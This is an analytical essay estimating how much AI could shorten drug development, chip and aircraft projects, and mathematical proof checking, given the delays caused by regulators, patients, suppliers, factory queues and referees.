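Tenfold is probably too optimistic, because Hebenstreit and colleagues count ethics approval and journal review as cognitive work that AI makes 100 times faster, even though people outside the laboratory do that work. The paper cites average ethics-approval times of 50 to 138 days, and a study in which peer review took 17 weeks although reviewers spend only about six hours on each review. If six of the 24 months were such waits and did not get shorter, the project would take 9.5 months, a 3.8-fold speedup.

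The researchers also asked eight senior biomedical scientists to apply these speedup factors to projects they had led, which had taken six years on average. Seven of the eight thought the factors were too high for running experiments, and seven thought they were too high for forming hypotheses. They were more hopeful about paperwork, and four of the seven who rated ethics approval found a hundredfold speedup plausible. All eight thought the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would be at least a moderate limit. Eight is a small sample, and scientists may find it easier to imagine AI doing an ethics committee's work than their own. But some of their objections were about how long physical processes take, which they are well placed to judge. For example, one had run an experiment that measured an effect three months after treatment.

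The best-known drug from AI-led discovery is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for a disease that scars the lungs. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite the company's report that getting from the start of discovery to a candidate for further testing took 18 months, instead of at least five or six years. That baseline is much longer than the 31.2 months in the health department's report, so the time saved depends heavily on the point from which one measures. If discovery normally takes 66 months and the trials and review take another 86, cutting discovery to 18 months would make the whole process 1.5 times faster, and instant discovery would make it 1.8 times faster. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase 3 trial.

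Zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis drug, is further along. It beat an existing Bristol Myers Squibb drug in a head-to-head trial (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). The FDA has begun its review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is disputed because Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval as of October 2026.

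### Waiting for patients

About 70 months pass between the first human trial and the application for approval. The company spends this time recruiting, treating and observing patients, and preparing the next trial.

Before recruiting patients, a drug company has to find hospitals willing to take part, agree contracts with them and obtain ethics approval. The hospitals then have to find patients who fit the trial's criteria and agree to join. Enrolment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article in Applied Clinical Trials by Brian O'Dwyer, an executive at IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies.

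Enrolment time is the number of patients divided by the number recruited per month. If a Phase 3 trial needs 630 patients, and each of 100 hospitals recruits two every five months, enrolment takes about 16 months. With 200 hospitals recruiting at the same rate, it would take about eight. In a common disease, this is mostly reply time, because the patients already exist and hospitals have to find them, explain the trial and get their consent. In a rare disease, a hospital may have to wait for someone to fall ill, and more staff would not shorten that wait.

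Enrolling patients faster doesn't shorten their treatment and follow-up. If each patient needs 12 months of treatment and follow-up, the trial takes 28 months with 100 hospitals and 20 months with 200. It would still take 12 months if every patient joined on the first day.

The averages don't separate reply time from physical duration, but an example gives a rough idea of how much faster drug development could go without any reply time. Suppose the animal studies need six months, and patients need three months of treatment and observation in Phase 1, six in Phase 2 and twelve in Phase 3. That totals 27 months, so the ceiling on the speedup would be 117/27, or about 4.3. The ceiling would be much higher for an infection that clears up in a week, and might be below 2 for a disease that takes years to get worse.

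### Gaps between trials

Between the first patient and the application, there may be periods when no trial is running. Applied Clinical Trials' *Characterizing White Space in the Quest to Drive Development Speed* (2021) describes a study by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, which drew on the 377 drugs approved between 2008 and 2018. Among the programmes without expedited review, 82% had a gap between the end of Phase 2 and the start of the main Phase 3 trials that averaged 17 months. In the other 18%, the two phases overlapped. The average gap grew from 12 months for drugs approved up to 2013 to 21.6 months for later ones.

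The 17 months can't be subtracted from the 117, because in the health department's averages Phase 3 starts nearly seven months before Phase 2 ends, which leaves no gap to remove. The studies cover different drugs, and a phase can consist of several trials, some of which continue after the next phase has begun.

Executives whom the Tufts researchers interviewed gave four main reasons for the gaps:

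- long exchanges with regulators
- decisions that companies made late, with incomplete or unsuitable information
- failure to plan ahead, for example, for manufacturing the drug for the next trial
- disagreement inside the company

One company estimated that it spent four to five months on exchanges with regulators and then settling the Phase 3 plan. If that were typical, it would account for about a quarter of the average gap. Several executives thought that companies ask regulators for more advice than they need. Companies therefore seem to control much of the gap, and agents that analyse Phase 2 results and draft the next trial plan overnight should help shorten it.

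Manufacturing is harder to speed up. One executive said that producing the final form of a complex drug at large scale can take months or even years. A company could start before the Phase 2 results arrive, but only 36% of drugs advance from Phase 2 to Phase 3, so most of that early work would be wasted.

IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps grew by three months in 2025 and that the trials themselves also took longer. According to institute figures that O'Dwyer cites in Applied Clinical Trials, clinical development as a whole took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, matching the 2022 peak. The institute evidently measures a longer period than the health department's report does, or a slower set of drugs. If ten years is the better figure, making the non-clinical stage instant would make the whole process only about 1.3 times as fast.

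This rise is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. A drug that finished ten years of clinical development in 2025 entered its first trial around 2015 and went through most of its trials before capable AI existed. Enrolment times better reflect how companies work now, and they also got longer, though partly because the mix of trials changed. Enrolment in cancer trials became faster, but these trials also made up a larger share of the total.

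### How quickly a regulator can answer

Companies spend nearly all of the FDA's review waiting for the agency to reply, and in June 2025 it announced a pilot to test how far it could shorten that wait. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* sets a target of one to two months for selected products, compared with six months or more under its other priority programmes. A company with a voucher can submit its application in parts, so that reviewers can start reading before the rest is ready. After reaching their own recommendation, the reviewers discuss it with a panel of senior officials.

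In February 2026 the FDA (2026) approved a new use of the lung cancer drug Hernexeos 44 days after filing. But the agency had awarded the voucher 68 days before filing, and some of the work could take place in that period. CSPI (2026), a consumer group that opposes the voucher programme, therefore counts 112 days from voucher to approval. The reviewers also knew the drug, since the FDA had approved it in August 2025 for patients who had tried another treatment.

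CSPI found that the first seven products took an average of 102 days to go from voucher to approval. One received its voucher only three days before approval, and the other six averaged 119 days. Both averages are longer than the headline figure, but they make little difference to the ceiling on the speedup. If the non-clinical stage were instant and review took 112 days instead of 44, development would take 73 months instead of 71, and the speedup would still be about 1.6.

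It is much less clear that the FDA could answer everybody this quickly. By November 2026 it had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the products, several at least eight months sooner than usual (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). Officials chose these products, and at least nine of the 22 were already in another fast or special programme. CSPI also cites press reports that the FDA's dermatology division had to work exclusively on one voucher drug and still asked for more time. When a division puts one application first, the others wait longer. The agency is also still short of staff after a mass departure in 2025, according to Bilodeau (2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*), which leaves little spare capacity for a general speedup.

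Critics also think the reviews were too hasty. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. CSPI points to a study of drugs approved between 1997 and 2014, in which those from expedited programmes had a 38% higher rate of later changes to their safety labels. Haste may not be the cause, because expedited programmes often deal with serious diseases and accept less evidence at the start. It is too early to know how the voucher drugs compare. The FDA says they have to meet the same standards as other drugs.

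The accusation of favouritism is harder to dismiss. A product could qualify for a voucher by being affordable or made in America, neither of which affects whether it works. CSPI counted ten vouchers for drugs from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. Three more went to companies developing psychedelic drugs, six days after President Trump had ordered the FDA to favour such treatments. An answer within weeks is valuable, so a regulator that can give one to only a few applicants may be tempted to show favouritism. Treating all applicants alike would remove that temptation, but it would require far more reviewers.

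McGovern cites a Reuters report from November 2026 that the FDA has shelved the programme. The health department denies this, but the agency has awarded no new vouchers since Marty Makary, the commissioner who started the programme, left in May. Career scientists have taken back control of the timelines for the remaining drugs. An official who insists on faster replies can evidently shorten the wait by months, but it may lengthen again after that official leaves.

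### Whether AI can shorten the trials

If the review took only a few weeks, trials would take up most of the remaining time. AI could shorten them, or at least reduce the number companies have to run, if it produced drugs more likely to work.

Some evidence suggests that AI leads to better drug candidates. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compared small companies' programmes with and without AI. Programmes using AI passed Phase 1 75% of the time, well above the rate for the others, and did about as well as the others in Phase 2. Roland takes this as a good sign, since a method that merely pushed weak drugs through Phase 1 would lead to more failures in Phase 2. The number of programmes was small, and Roland found no effect yet on overall speed.

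An earlier analysis by the Boston Consulting Group had similar results, with AI-discovered drugs succeeding 80–90% of the time in Phase 1 but only around 40% in Phase 2, close to the usual Phase 2 rate. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, draws the gloomier conclusion that AI has become good at designing molecules that the body tolerates but hasn't been shown to pick targets that help patients. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, report that a review in a scientific journal likewise called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited".

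The health department's figures give an idea of how much better candidates would be worth. Of all the drugs that start non-clinical development, 68% reach Phase 1. Then 60.2% of those reach Phase 2, 35.9% of the rest reach Phase 3, 65.5% get as far as an application and 88.3% win approval. Multiplying these gives 8.5%, or about one success in twelve. Suppose a company worked on one candidate at a time and started the next whenever one failed. With the stage times given earlier, it could expect to wait this long for an approval:

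| What changes | Expected years | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 1 |
| Phase 1 success rises to 75% | 50 | 1.2 |
| Phase 2 success doubles to 72% | 32 | 1.8 |
| Non-clinical stage becomes instant | 27 | 2.1 |
| Instant non-clinical stage and doubled Phase 2 success | 16 | 3.6 |

In practice, companies pursue many candidates at once, so they don't wait 58 years. The calculation matters when researchers have to learn from each failure before making the next attempt, as they may with a poorly understood disease. Fast discovery then gives a larger speedup than the 1.4 calculated for a single successful drug, because every failed candidate also went through the non-clinical stage, and few reached Phase 3.

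A more effective drug can also be tested in a smaller trial. The formula for online experiments, n = 16p(1 − p)/d², also applies to clinical trials. Suppose 40% of patients recover on the existing treatment. A company needs 384 patients per group to show that a new drug raises this to 50%. If the drug raises it to 60%, the company needs only 96 per group. At 40 recruits a month, the smaller trial takes five months to enrol instead of 19. With a year of follow-up, it lasts 17 months instead of 31.

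The smaller trial would reveal less about safety. If 384 people take the drug, there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one in 128. With 96 people, the side effect would have to affect one in 32 to give the same chance. A regulator may therefore require more patients than the company needs to prove that the drug works, particularly if millions of apparently healthy people will take it for decades.

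A company can shorten a trial by using a surrogate measure, something that changes sooner than survival and that doctors expect will predict it. The main evidence for the new use of Hernexeos, for example, was that tumours shrank substantially in 76% of patients, compared with 30–45% on the usual treatments. The FDA also approved a pill in July 2026 for lowering cholesterol, which takes far less time to show than a fall in heart attacks. AI might well find new surrogates in medical records, but somebody has to check that they predict how patients fare. Where the records aren't enough to show this, the check takes as long as the trials the surrogate is meant to replace.

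Experts whom Sertkaya and Berger consulted expected adaptive trials, which change course as results come in, to shorten drug development by only 1.6%, or about two months. The estimated cost of a new drug fell by 23% with adaptive trials, mostly because the experts expected more drugs to succeed. These estimates don't account for recent AI.

Investors disagree about how much AI can help run trials. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners told Primack and Rychlewski that AI would transform the industry once it had better biological data, though faster progress would also need regulatory reform. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital feared that companies would use AI for statistics and writing documents, but not for the harder work of signing up hundreds of hospitals and finding patients. That work takes up most of the 16 months of enrolment.

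AI could even make enrolment slower. Pearlman cites the investor Bruce Booth's warning that AI tools work best on familiar biology, so everyone uses them to design drugs for the same targets. Booth counts more than 100 programmes for each of the eight most popular targets. Spending more doesn't increase the number of patients, and if twice as many trials recruit from the same group, a trial that used to fill up in 16 months takes 32. Companies could avoid this by using AI to reject more drug candidates before testing them in patients. Doing this well would require predicting which drugs will fail in Phase 2, and the results so far give little sign that AI can do so.

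## Chips and aircraft: waiting for suppliers

Hardware companies wait mainly for other companies, rather than for patients and regulators as drug companies do. Few firms that design a chip or an aircraft make all the parts themselves, and a part that takes six months to arrive may take only a day to make.

### From specification to working chip

A chip designer starts from a specification, describes the circuit in code, and uses simulations and proofs to verify that the circuit meets the specification. Software then turns the code into a layout, the pattern for each layer of the chip. The designer sends this layout to the factory, a step called *tape-out*. The factory builds up the layers on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many chips. After the chips are cut out, packaged and tested, the designer tries out the first ones in a laboratory. If they don't work well enough, the designer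 has to correct the design and send it through the factory again.

AI agents can already design simple chips very quickly. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an agent a 219-word description of a processor, and within 12 hours it had produced a verified layout ready to send to a factory. The processor was about as powerful as a cheap Intel one from 2011. Leading-edge chips are far more complicated, and according to Krishna and colleagues, bringing one to market usually takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes how, two months later, a newer version of the agent spent 80 hours designing an accelerator, a chip specialised for running AI models. The agent loaded the design onto an FPGA, a chip that users can reconfigure after manufacture. This avoids sending the design to a factory, but an FPGA is usually slower and uses more power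 than a chip made for the purpose.

Jalapeño, which OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom to run its models, is the best-documented recent case of a large chip. OpenAI (2026) reports that the project went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, partly because its own models helped. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* puts the usual time at 18 to 24 months, but notes that Broadcom also saves time by reusing circuits from earlier chips. The nine months also exclude preparation, and Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out in November 2025.

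| Stage | Duration | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Design and verification | usually 18–24 months, 9 for Jalapeño | engineers and simulations |
| Making the wafers | 12 weeks on average, 14–20 for advanced chips | processing and queues |
| Packaging and testing | up to 6 weeks | processing and queues |
| Trying out the first chips | at least 3 months for Jalapeño | engineers and software |

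The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, published the factory times in 2021, and EmbeddedRelated, a website for engineers, quotes them. They still seem about right. By late August 2026, nine months after tape-out, OpenAI had been working with physical Jalapeño chips for only three months. The first chips therefore took about six months to arrive, which matches the trade group's upper limit of 26 weeks for manufacture and packaging.

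### One pass through the factory or two

A chip project might need 18 months of design and verification, six months of manufacture and packaging, and three months in the laboratory, for a total of 27 months. If design and verification became instant, nine months would remain, so the project could be at most three times as fast.

A second pass lowers the maximum speedup. If engineers need two months to correct the design, and the new version then takes another six months in the factory and three in the laboratory, the project takes 38 months. Instant design and verification would still leave 18 months of factory and laboratory time.

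| Project | Months now | Months with instant design and verification | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-month design, one pass | 27 | 9 | 3.0 |
| 18-month design, two passes | 38 | 18 | 2.1 |
| 9-month design, one pass | 18 | 9 | 2.0 |
| 9-month design, two passes | 29 | 18 | 1.6 |

The rows with two passes are probably the better guide. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5% of respondents working on chips said their first version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens sells verification software, and many of the 320 chip respondents worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. A second pass can also be used to improve a chip that already works. The first version of Jalapeño worked, but OpenAI sent the factory a second one that does about 25% more work per watt.

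If better verification made the second pass unnecessary, a project that used to take 38 months would take nine. That speedup of 4.2 is larger than any in the table. Verification takes up roughly half of project time and most projects run late, according to Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), so there is room for improvement. An agent that writes and runs tests overnight could check much more before tape-out. But large simulations take machine time however quickly an agent writes them, and the survey's respondents also blamed extra passes on power, timing and firmware (the chip's built-in software).

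Wang points out that a slower check can shorten a project. In the example, a second pass adds 11 months, so an extra month of verification saves time on average if it lowers the chance of a second pass by more than 1/11, or about nine percentage points. Avoiding a second pass would also save money, since a set of masks, the stencils a factory uses to print a chip's layers, costs more than $30 million for the most advanced chips.

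The second pass can be shorter than the first if the fault is only in the wiring, which the factory adds last. A company can keep some wafers half-finished and complete them to the corrected design. EmbeddedRelated quotes one maker of simple chips that could turn such wafers into finished products in as little as five weeks.

Wang's hypothetical schedule for a whole chip has similar proportions to the 27-month example. It assigns 70% of the time to work before tape-out, 20% to manufacture, assembly and production testing, and 10% to trying out the finished chip. Making the first 70% instant would make the whole project 3.3 times faster. In Wang's central scenario for the next three to five years, design becomes four times faster and verification twice as fast, but the whole project becomes only 1.47 times faster.

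The speedup also depends on how much engineers have to recheck after each change. In Wang's example, AI-written code makes a design change only 1.235 times faster because engineers still repeat every check, which takes 70% of the original time. If they could safely repeat only a quarter of the checks, and spent 4% of the original time tracking which ones to repeat, the change would go 3.1 times faster than originally. Nobody has yet measured how often real changes affect little enough of a design to allow this.

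### Queues in automated factories

Chip factories are a good test of whether automation removes waiting, because machines do nearly all the work and run day and night. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), a doctoral thesis, followed more than 16,000 batches of wafers through a Bosch factory in Reutlingen, Germany, in 2018. The factory made sensors for cars and electronics on about 500 machines. Most batches took 15 to 100 days, including 5 to 37 days inside a machine. Half of the batches spent more than 70% of their time waiting.

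The total time for the middle batch was therefore about 3.3 times its processing time. This is typical of the industry, for which Lauter, Ehm and Reiner (2025) give a usual range of 3 to 5 in *Applying Operating Curve Principles to Non-Manufacturing Processes*. Two of the three work at the chipmaker Infineon. They also measured an office task, writing certificates of employment for departing staff, which took on average 74 times as long as the work it contained. They measured only seven cases, but the difference suggests that an automated factory wastes far less time than an office does.

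Wafers wait because a fully equipped factory can cost more than $5 billion and its owner wants to keep the machines busy. For a machine with no duplicate, INFICON's *The Three Fundamental Drivers of Fab Cycle Time* uses the single-reviewer formula, adjusted for variability. The ratio of total time to processing time is roughly

1 + αρ/(1 − ρ),

where ρ is utilisation and α is larger when arrivals and processing times are more irregular. It gives these ratios:

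| Utilisation | Steady flow (α = 0.5) | Ordinary flow (α = 1) | Irregular flow (α = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 80% | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 10 | 14.5 |
| 95% | 10.5 | 20 | 29.5 |

A factory that makes its flow steadier can choose between shorter waits and more output. Lauter and colleagues give the example of a factory that lowers its costs by about 10% by cutting α from 1.5 to 0.5 and raising utilisation from 70% to 90%. By the formula, the ratio would rise from 4.5 to 5.5, so its wafers would wait slightly longer than before. If the factory had kept utilisation at 70%, they would have finished in about half the original time.

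The owner faces the same choice when AI improves the factory itself. Wang cites an industry analysis that linked AI to 3–5% more output from the equipment in some uses. For a steady machine at 90% utilisation, 5% more capacity would lower the ratio from 5.5 to 4, and wafers would finish in 27% less time. This happens only if the owner takes no extra orders, which is unlikely while customers are waiting to place them.

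Real factories follow the formula only loosely. INFICON's *Rethinking Cycle Time Drivers in High-Mix Semiconductor Fabs* examined 18 months of records from a working factory and found almost no relationship between how busy a type of machine was and how long wafers took there. The correlation was −0.10, whereas theory predicts a clearly positive one. INFICON, which sells software to chip factories, thinks this is because managers send extra staff to the busiest machines. Irregular processing times had a slightly stronger correlation with how long wafers took, at 0.13, but that accounts for less than 2% of the variation.

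Processing the silicon does not require this waiting time, so it counts as reply time rather than physical duration, even though no person is slow to answer. If advanced chips wait in the same proportion as Bosch's sensors, only about six of their 20 weeks in the factory are spent on processing. Without queues, manufacture and packaging would then take 12 weeks instead of 26, and the ceiling for the 18-month design with one pass would rise from 3 to 4.7. This estimate is rough because Bosch's machines and products are much simpler, and some of the processing time at Bosch was spent setting up or repairing machines.

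A factory can speed up somewhat without standing half-empty. EmbeddedRelated quotes a 2017 estimate that factories took 1 to 1.5 days per layer on average and the best took 0.8. An owner could also let one urgent batch go first at every machine. That batch would avoid most of the queueing, but the other batches would wait longer.

### Waiting for a place in the factory

The 14 to 20 weeks start when the blank wafers enter the factory, but the customer may already have waited much longer for a production slot. In the second quarter of 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could make 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month with its 3-nanometre process and still had a backlog, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reported in March 2026 that TSMC would be unable to build enough capacity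 for at least two more years. Not every order waits that long, because some customers reserved wafers earlier and get them at once, though others may get none. TSMC also plans to raise prices by up to 15%, which should discourage some demand.

Faster chip design may lengthen this queue, since every company that finishes a competitive design will want wafers from the same factories.

Adding capacity is slow and expensive because it needs more machines, including the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. In an older article, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that ten of these, at $150 million each, could support only about 15,000 3-nanometre wafers a month. At that rate, increasing TSMC's capacity by a tenth would take about 11 more machines, or $1.7 billion for this one step. A new process also normally goes through about a year of trial production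 before a factory makes chips in volume.

Memory is scarce too. The high-bandwidth memory in AI accelerators takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, so a production line switched to it makes about a third as many bits. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reports shortages of both advanced logic chips and memory, and says the largest data-centre companies would spend even more if they could get more of them.

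The finished chips need electricity. Shan and colleagues write that grid connections repeatedly take longer than obtaining the hardware or constructing the building. A connection involves all three kinds of delay. The utility has to give permission, other applicants may be ahead in the queue, and somebody has to make and install the lines and transformers. Some companies generate their own power on site while they wait. The AI company xAI relies heavily on this at its Colossus 2 data centre, whose grid connection lags far behind. On-site generation avoids the wait for the utility, but xAI still has to get turbines from a supplier.

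OpenAI planned to install the first Jalapeño chips by the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the production to come at the end of 2027, about 34 months after the nine-month design period began. Even if the design had been instant, the wait for large numbers of chips would still have been about 25 months, so faster design alone could have made the whole process at most about 1.4 times as fast. The 25 months include testing, the second version and the gradual increase in production, but OpenAI has not published how long each takes.

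Better design can partly make up for a shortage. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the Jalapeño chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak output as competing systems. If that holds in ordinary use, a data centre could do at least 50% more work without a larger grid connection. Shan and colleagues consider the comparison somewhat unfair because Jalapeño will compete with newer chips, but they found that it also did more work per watt than Nvidia's latest chips did in early results. AI also helped OpenAI shrink some of Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits by 8–10%, which leaves room for more computing power on each wafer.

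### Boom buys its own printer

Boom Supersonic, an American company developing a supersonic airliner, shortened its wait for a supplier's part by buying the machine that makes it. In *Vertical Integration*, its founder, Scholl, measures such waits with a "Slacker Index", the total lead time of a part divided by the time somebody spends working on it. Chip factories use the same ratio and typically score between 3 and 5, while a part that takes 12 hours to make and 12 months to arrive scores about 700.

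Boom needed turbine blades for the first prototype of its engine, Symphony. The best quote was $1 million for one engine's worth, with delivery in six months. The supplier thought it might save a month or two for several hundred thousand dollars more. Scholl then learned that printing a blade in metal took about 24 hours, and that a suitable printer cost about $2 million and could arrive within a couple of weeks. Boom bought one. Scholl says the engineers went through several versions of the blade in less time than the supplier would have needed to deliver the first blades.

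If engineers take five days to revise a blade, a round takes about 187 days with the supplier and six with the printer, which is 31 times faster. Ten rounds with the printer would take two months instead of five years.

Buying the printer also makes AI much more useful to Boom. If AI did the engineers' five days of work instantly, each round with the supplier would have taken 182 days instead of 187, a speedup of 1.03 times. With the printer, each round would drop from six days to one.

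These figures are for a single blade, but an engine needs many, and Scholl does not say how many the printer can make at once. If an engine needed 60 and the printer made them one at a time, printing a full set would take two months, which is only about three times faster than the supplier. Blades also need finishing and inspection after printing. The largest gain is therefore in testing new shapes, where one or two blades may be enough.

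### When a possible wait slows the work

Scholl's other example is a year-long delay that Boom avoided. After the first flight of its small test aircraft, XB-1, Boom decided to add a system to steady the aircraft's roll. The system used actuators, small devices that help move the control surfaces. Boom had a few spares, but the supplier quoted 52 weeks for more. The engineers broke two during testing, leaving one spare. They then took two weeks to review a single test plan, because breaking the last spare could have grounded the aircraft for a year and bankrupted the company.

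It never broke. The work took three months, and Scholl thinks it should have taken about half as long. XB-1 cost about $60,000 a day to run, so the six lost weeks cost roughly $2.5 million. Each actuator also cost $60,000, so Boom could have bought about 40 more for the same money.

A critical-path schedule would not have shown this delay, because nobody was waiting for a delivery. An AI agent might have drafted and checked the test plan in an hour, but the engineers would probably still have hesitated to risk the last spare on that plan. More spares would have let them work faster even with the same supplier lead time, but Boom would have had to order them a year ahead.

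### What buying the supplier costs

The printer cost as much as two sets of blades from the supplier, so Boom could recover its price quickly, though it also had to pay for metal, maintenance and operators. Few purchases pay for themselves this easily. A company that wanted to stop waiting for wafers would need its own chip factory, and to avoid queues there it would have to leave expensive machines idle much of the time. OpenAI designs its own chips but still depends on outside factories to make them and on partners such as Broadcom for much of the remaining work.

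A company that owns a machine also has to manage the queue for it. If other teams at Boom started sending parts to the printer and kept it busy 90% of the time, a one-day job would take an average of ten days by the single-reviewer formula. Boom could then decide which part went first, or buy a second printer, but it would have to pay for spare capacity, a cost the supplier used to avoid.

Boom still needs permission to fly its airliner and sell tickets. American rules have banned supersonic flight over land since the 1970s because of sonic booms. According to Arena Magazine, the company played a key role in persuading the White House to sign a 2025 order telling aviation authorities to revisit the ban. Political pressure shortened this wait, which more manufacturing equipment could not have done.

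The authorities must also certify that the aircraft is safe. When Alsever (2021) visited Boom, the company planned to fly its airliner for the first time in 2026 and carry paying passengers three years later, about eight years after her visit. Even if everything before the first flight had been instant, those last three years would have remained, so the plan could have been sped up by a factor of at most about 2.7. Those three years would include test flights as well as the regulator's decisions, and a printer could shorten them only when a test showed that a part needed changing.

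## Mathematics: replacing referees with machine-checked proofs

A proof needs no supplier, unlike an aircraft or a chip, and nothing has to grow or cure before someone can test it. After a mathematician writes it down, nearly all of the remaining wait is for other people to decide whether it is correct. That used to take months or years. During 2026, AI companies began using computers to check proofs within days, and for many results the wait stopped holding up the work.

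### Waiting for referees

An author normally sends a proof to a journal, whose editor asks one or more specialists to referee it. The referees, who are usually unpaid, read it when they have time and may return it for several rounds of corrections. *Same Time Next Year* (2020) analysed more than a million papers from 2019 and found that biomedical journals took a median of 146 days to publish a paper after receiving it. The median at *Nature Cell Biology* has been over a year for the past five years. *Hold On Hope* finds that most of the delay at cell biology journals comes before acceptance.

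A difficult proof can take much longer. In 2013 Harald Helfgott, a mathematician at France's National Center for Scientific Research, announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the corrected argument ran to more than 500 pages. It did not pass a machine check until November 2026, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports.

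Suppose a mathematician spends 60 days proving each theorem, then waits 180 days for a referee's approval before starting the next, which depends on it. Each round takes 240 days. If AI found the proofs instantly, a round would still take 180 days, a speedup of only 1.3. If a machine checked the proofs in a day but people still had to find them, a round would take 61 days, a speedup of 3.9. With both changes, a round would take one day, a speedup of 240.

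Few mathematicians are that cautious. Most post their papers online before any referee has seen them, and others build on them at their own risk. For example, in 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted a proof of a conjecture about quantum computers by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. Aaronson reports in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that they withdrew it after another mathematician, Paata Ivanishvili, found an apparently fatal flaw in one step.

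Unchecked results are riskier when AI produces them quickly. If each result has a 95% chance of being right and depends on the one before, a chain of ten has about a 60% chance of being entirely right. Agents might build such a chain in a week, whereas people might need years, during which somebody would probably notice a mistake.

### What a proof checker does

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its core, a small program called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from something it has already accepted. Proofs written for people leave out steps that experts find obvious, and anyone who formalises a proof (translates it into Lean) has to fill them in. This used to be slow work for specialists. In early September 2026, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days,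 writing about 13 million lines of code. By 9 November they could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine.

Lean also catches errors that referees miss. When the start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

People still have to check what Lean has accepted. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, or add an axiom that makes the theorem trivial, but a reader can quickly search for both. It is harder to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. If it doesn't, the result may be what noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* calls "a theorem that is true and off target". For instance, someone translating Helfgott's theorem might leave out "greater than 5". The statement would then be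 false, because the smallest sum of three primes is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, and Lean would accept a disproof that used 5 as a counterexample.

Reading a statement usually takes far less time than reading its proof, and people can do it before anyone has a proof, so this human check need not delay the result. Two mathematicians can also translate the same problem separately and prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent, which makes a mistake less likely. But most open problems still need translating. Left to Solve, a website where people set their AI agents to work on open problems, lists 57,410 of them, and only 1,939 have a Lean statement.

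An ordinary program can check solutions to some problems, without Lean. Epoch AI, a research group, collects open problems of this kind. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid with 668 rows of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. Such a grid is very hard to find, but a computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly.

A Lean proof may also cover less than the paper it comes with. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, which determines how calculus works on it. Lean verified that one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The six accompanying papers make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many such spaces (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional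 Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026), and readers have to check those claims in some other way.

### From expert review to a one-day check

At the beginning of 2026, AI companies still depended on experts to tell them whether a proof worked. OpenAI tried ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In the spring, OpenAI reported that its model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and that outside mathematicians had checked the proof and written a companion paper to explain it. By August the model could do more of the checking itself, and it formalised all ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

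The wait was shorter still for the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture is, roughly, that waves can focus extremely sharply only for brief moments, so they are much less concentrated at a typical moment. Mathematicians proved it in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's models found a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026 and translated it into Lean the next day. The company published both versions on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

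Formalising the proof therefore took about a day, and OpenAI spent the other week consulting outside experts. It asked them how to release the result and work with the field on it, and they advised publishing it directly, according to Yang (2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews. The company could presumably have published a week earlier, because it chose to wait for advice on how to publish rather than for a verdict on the proof.

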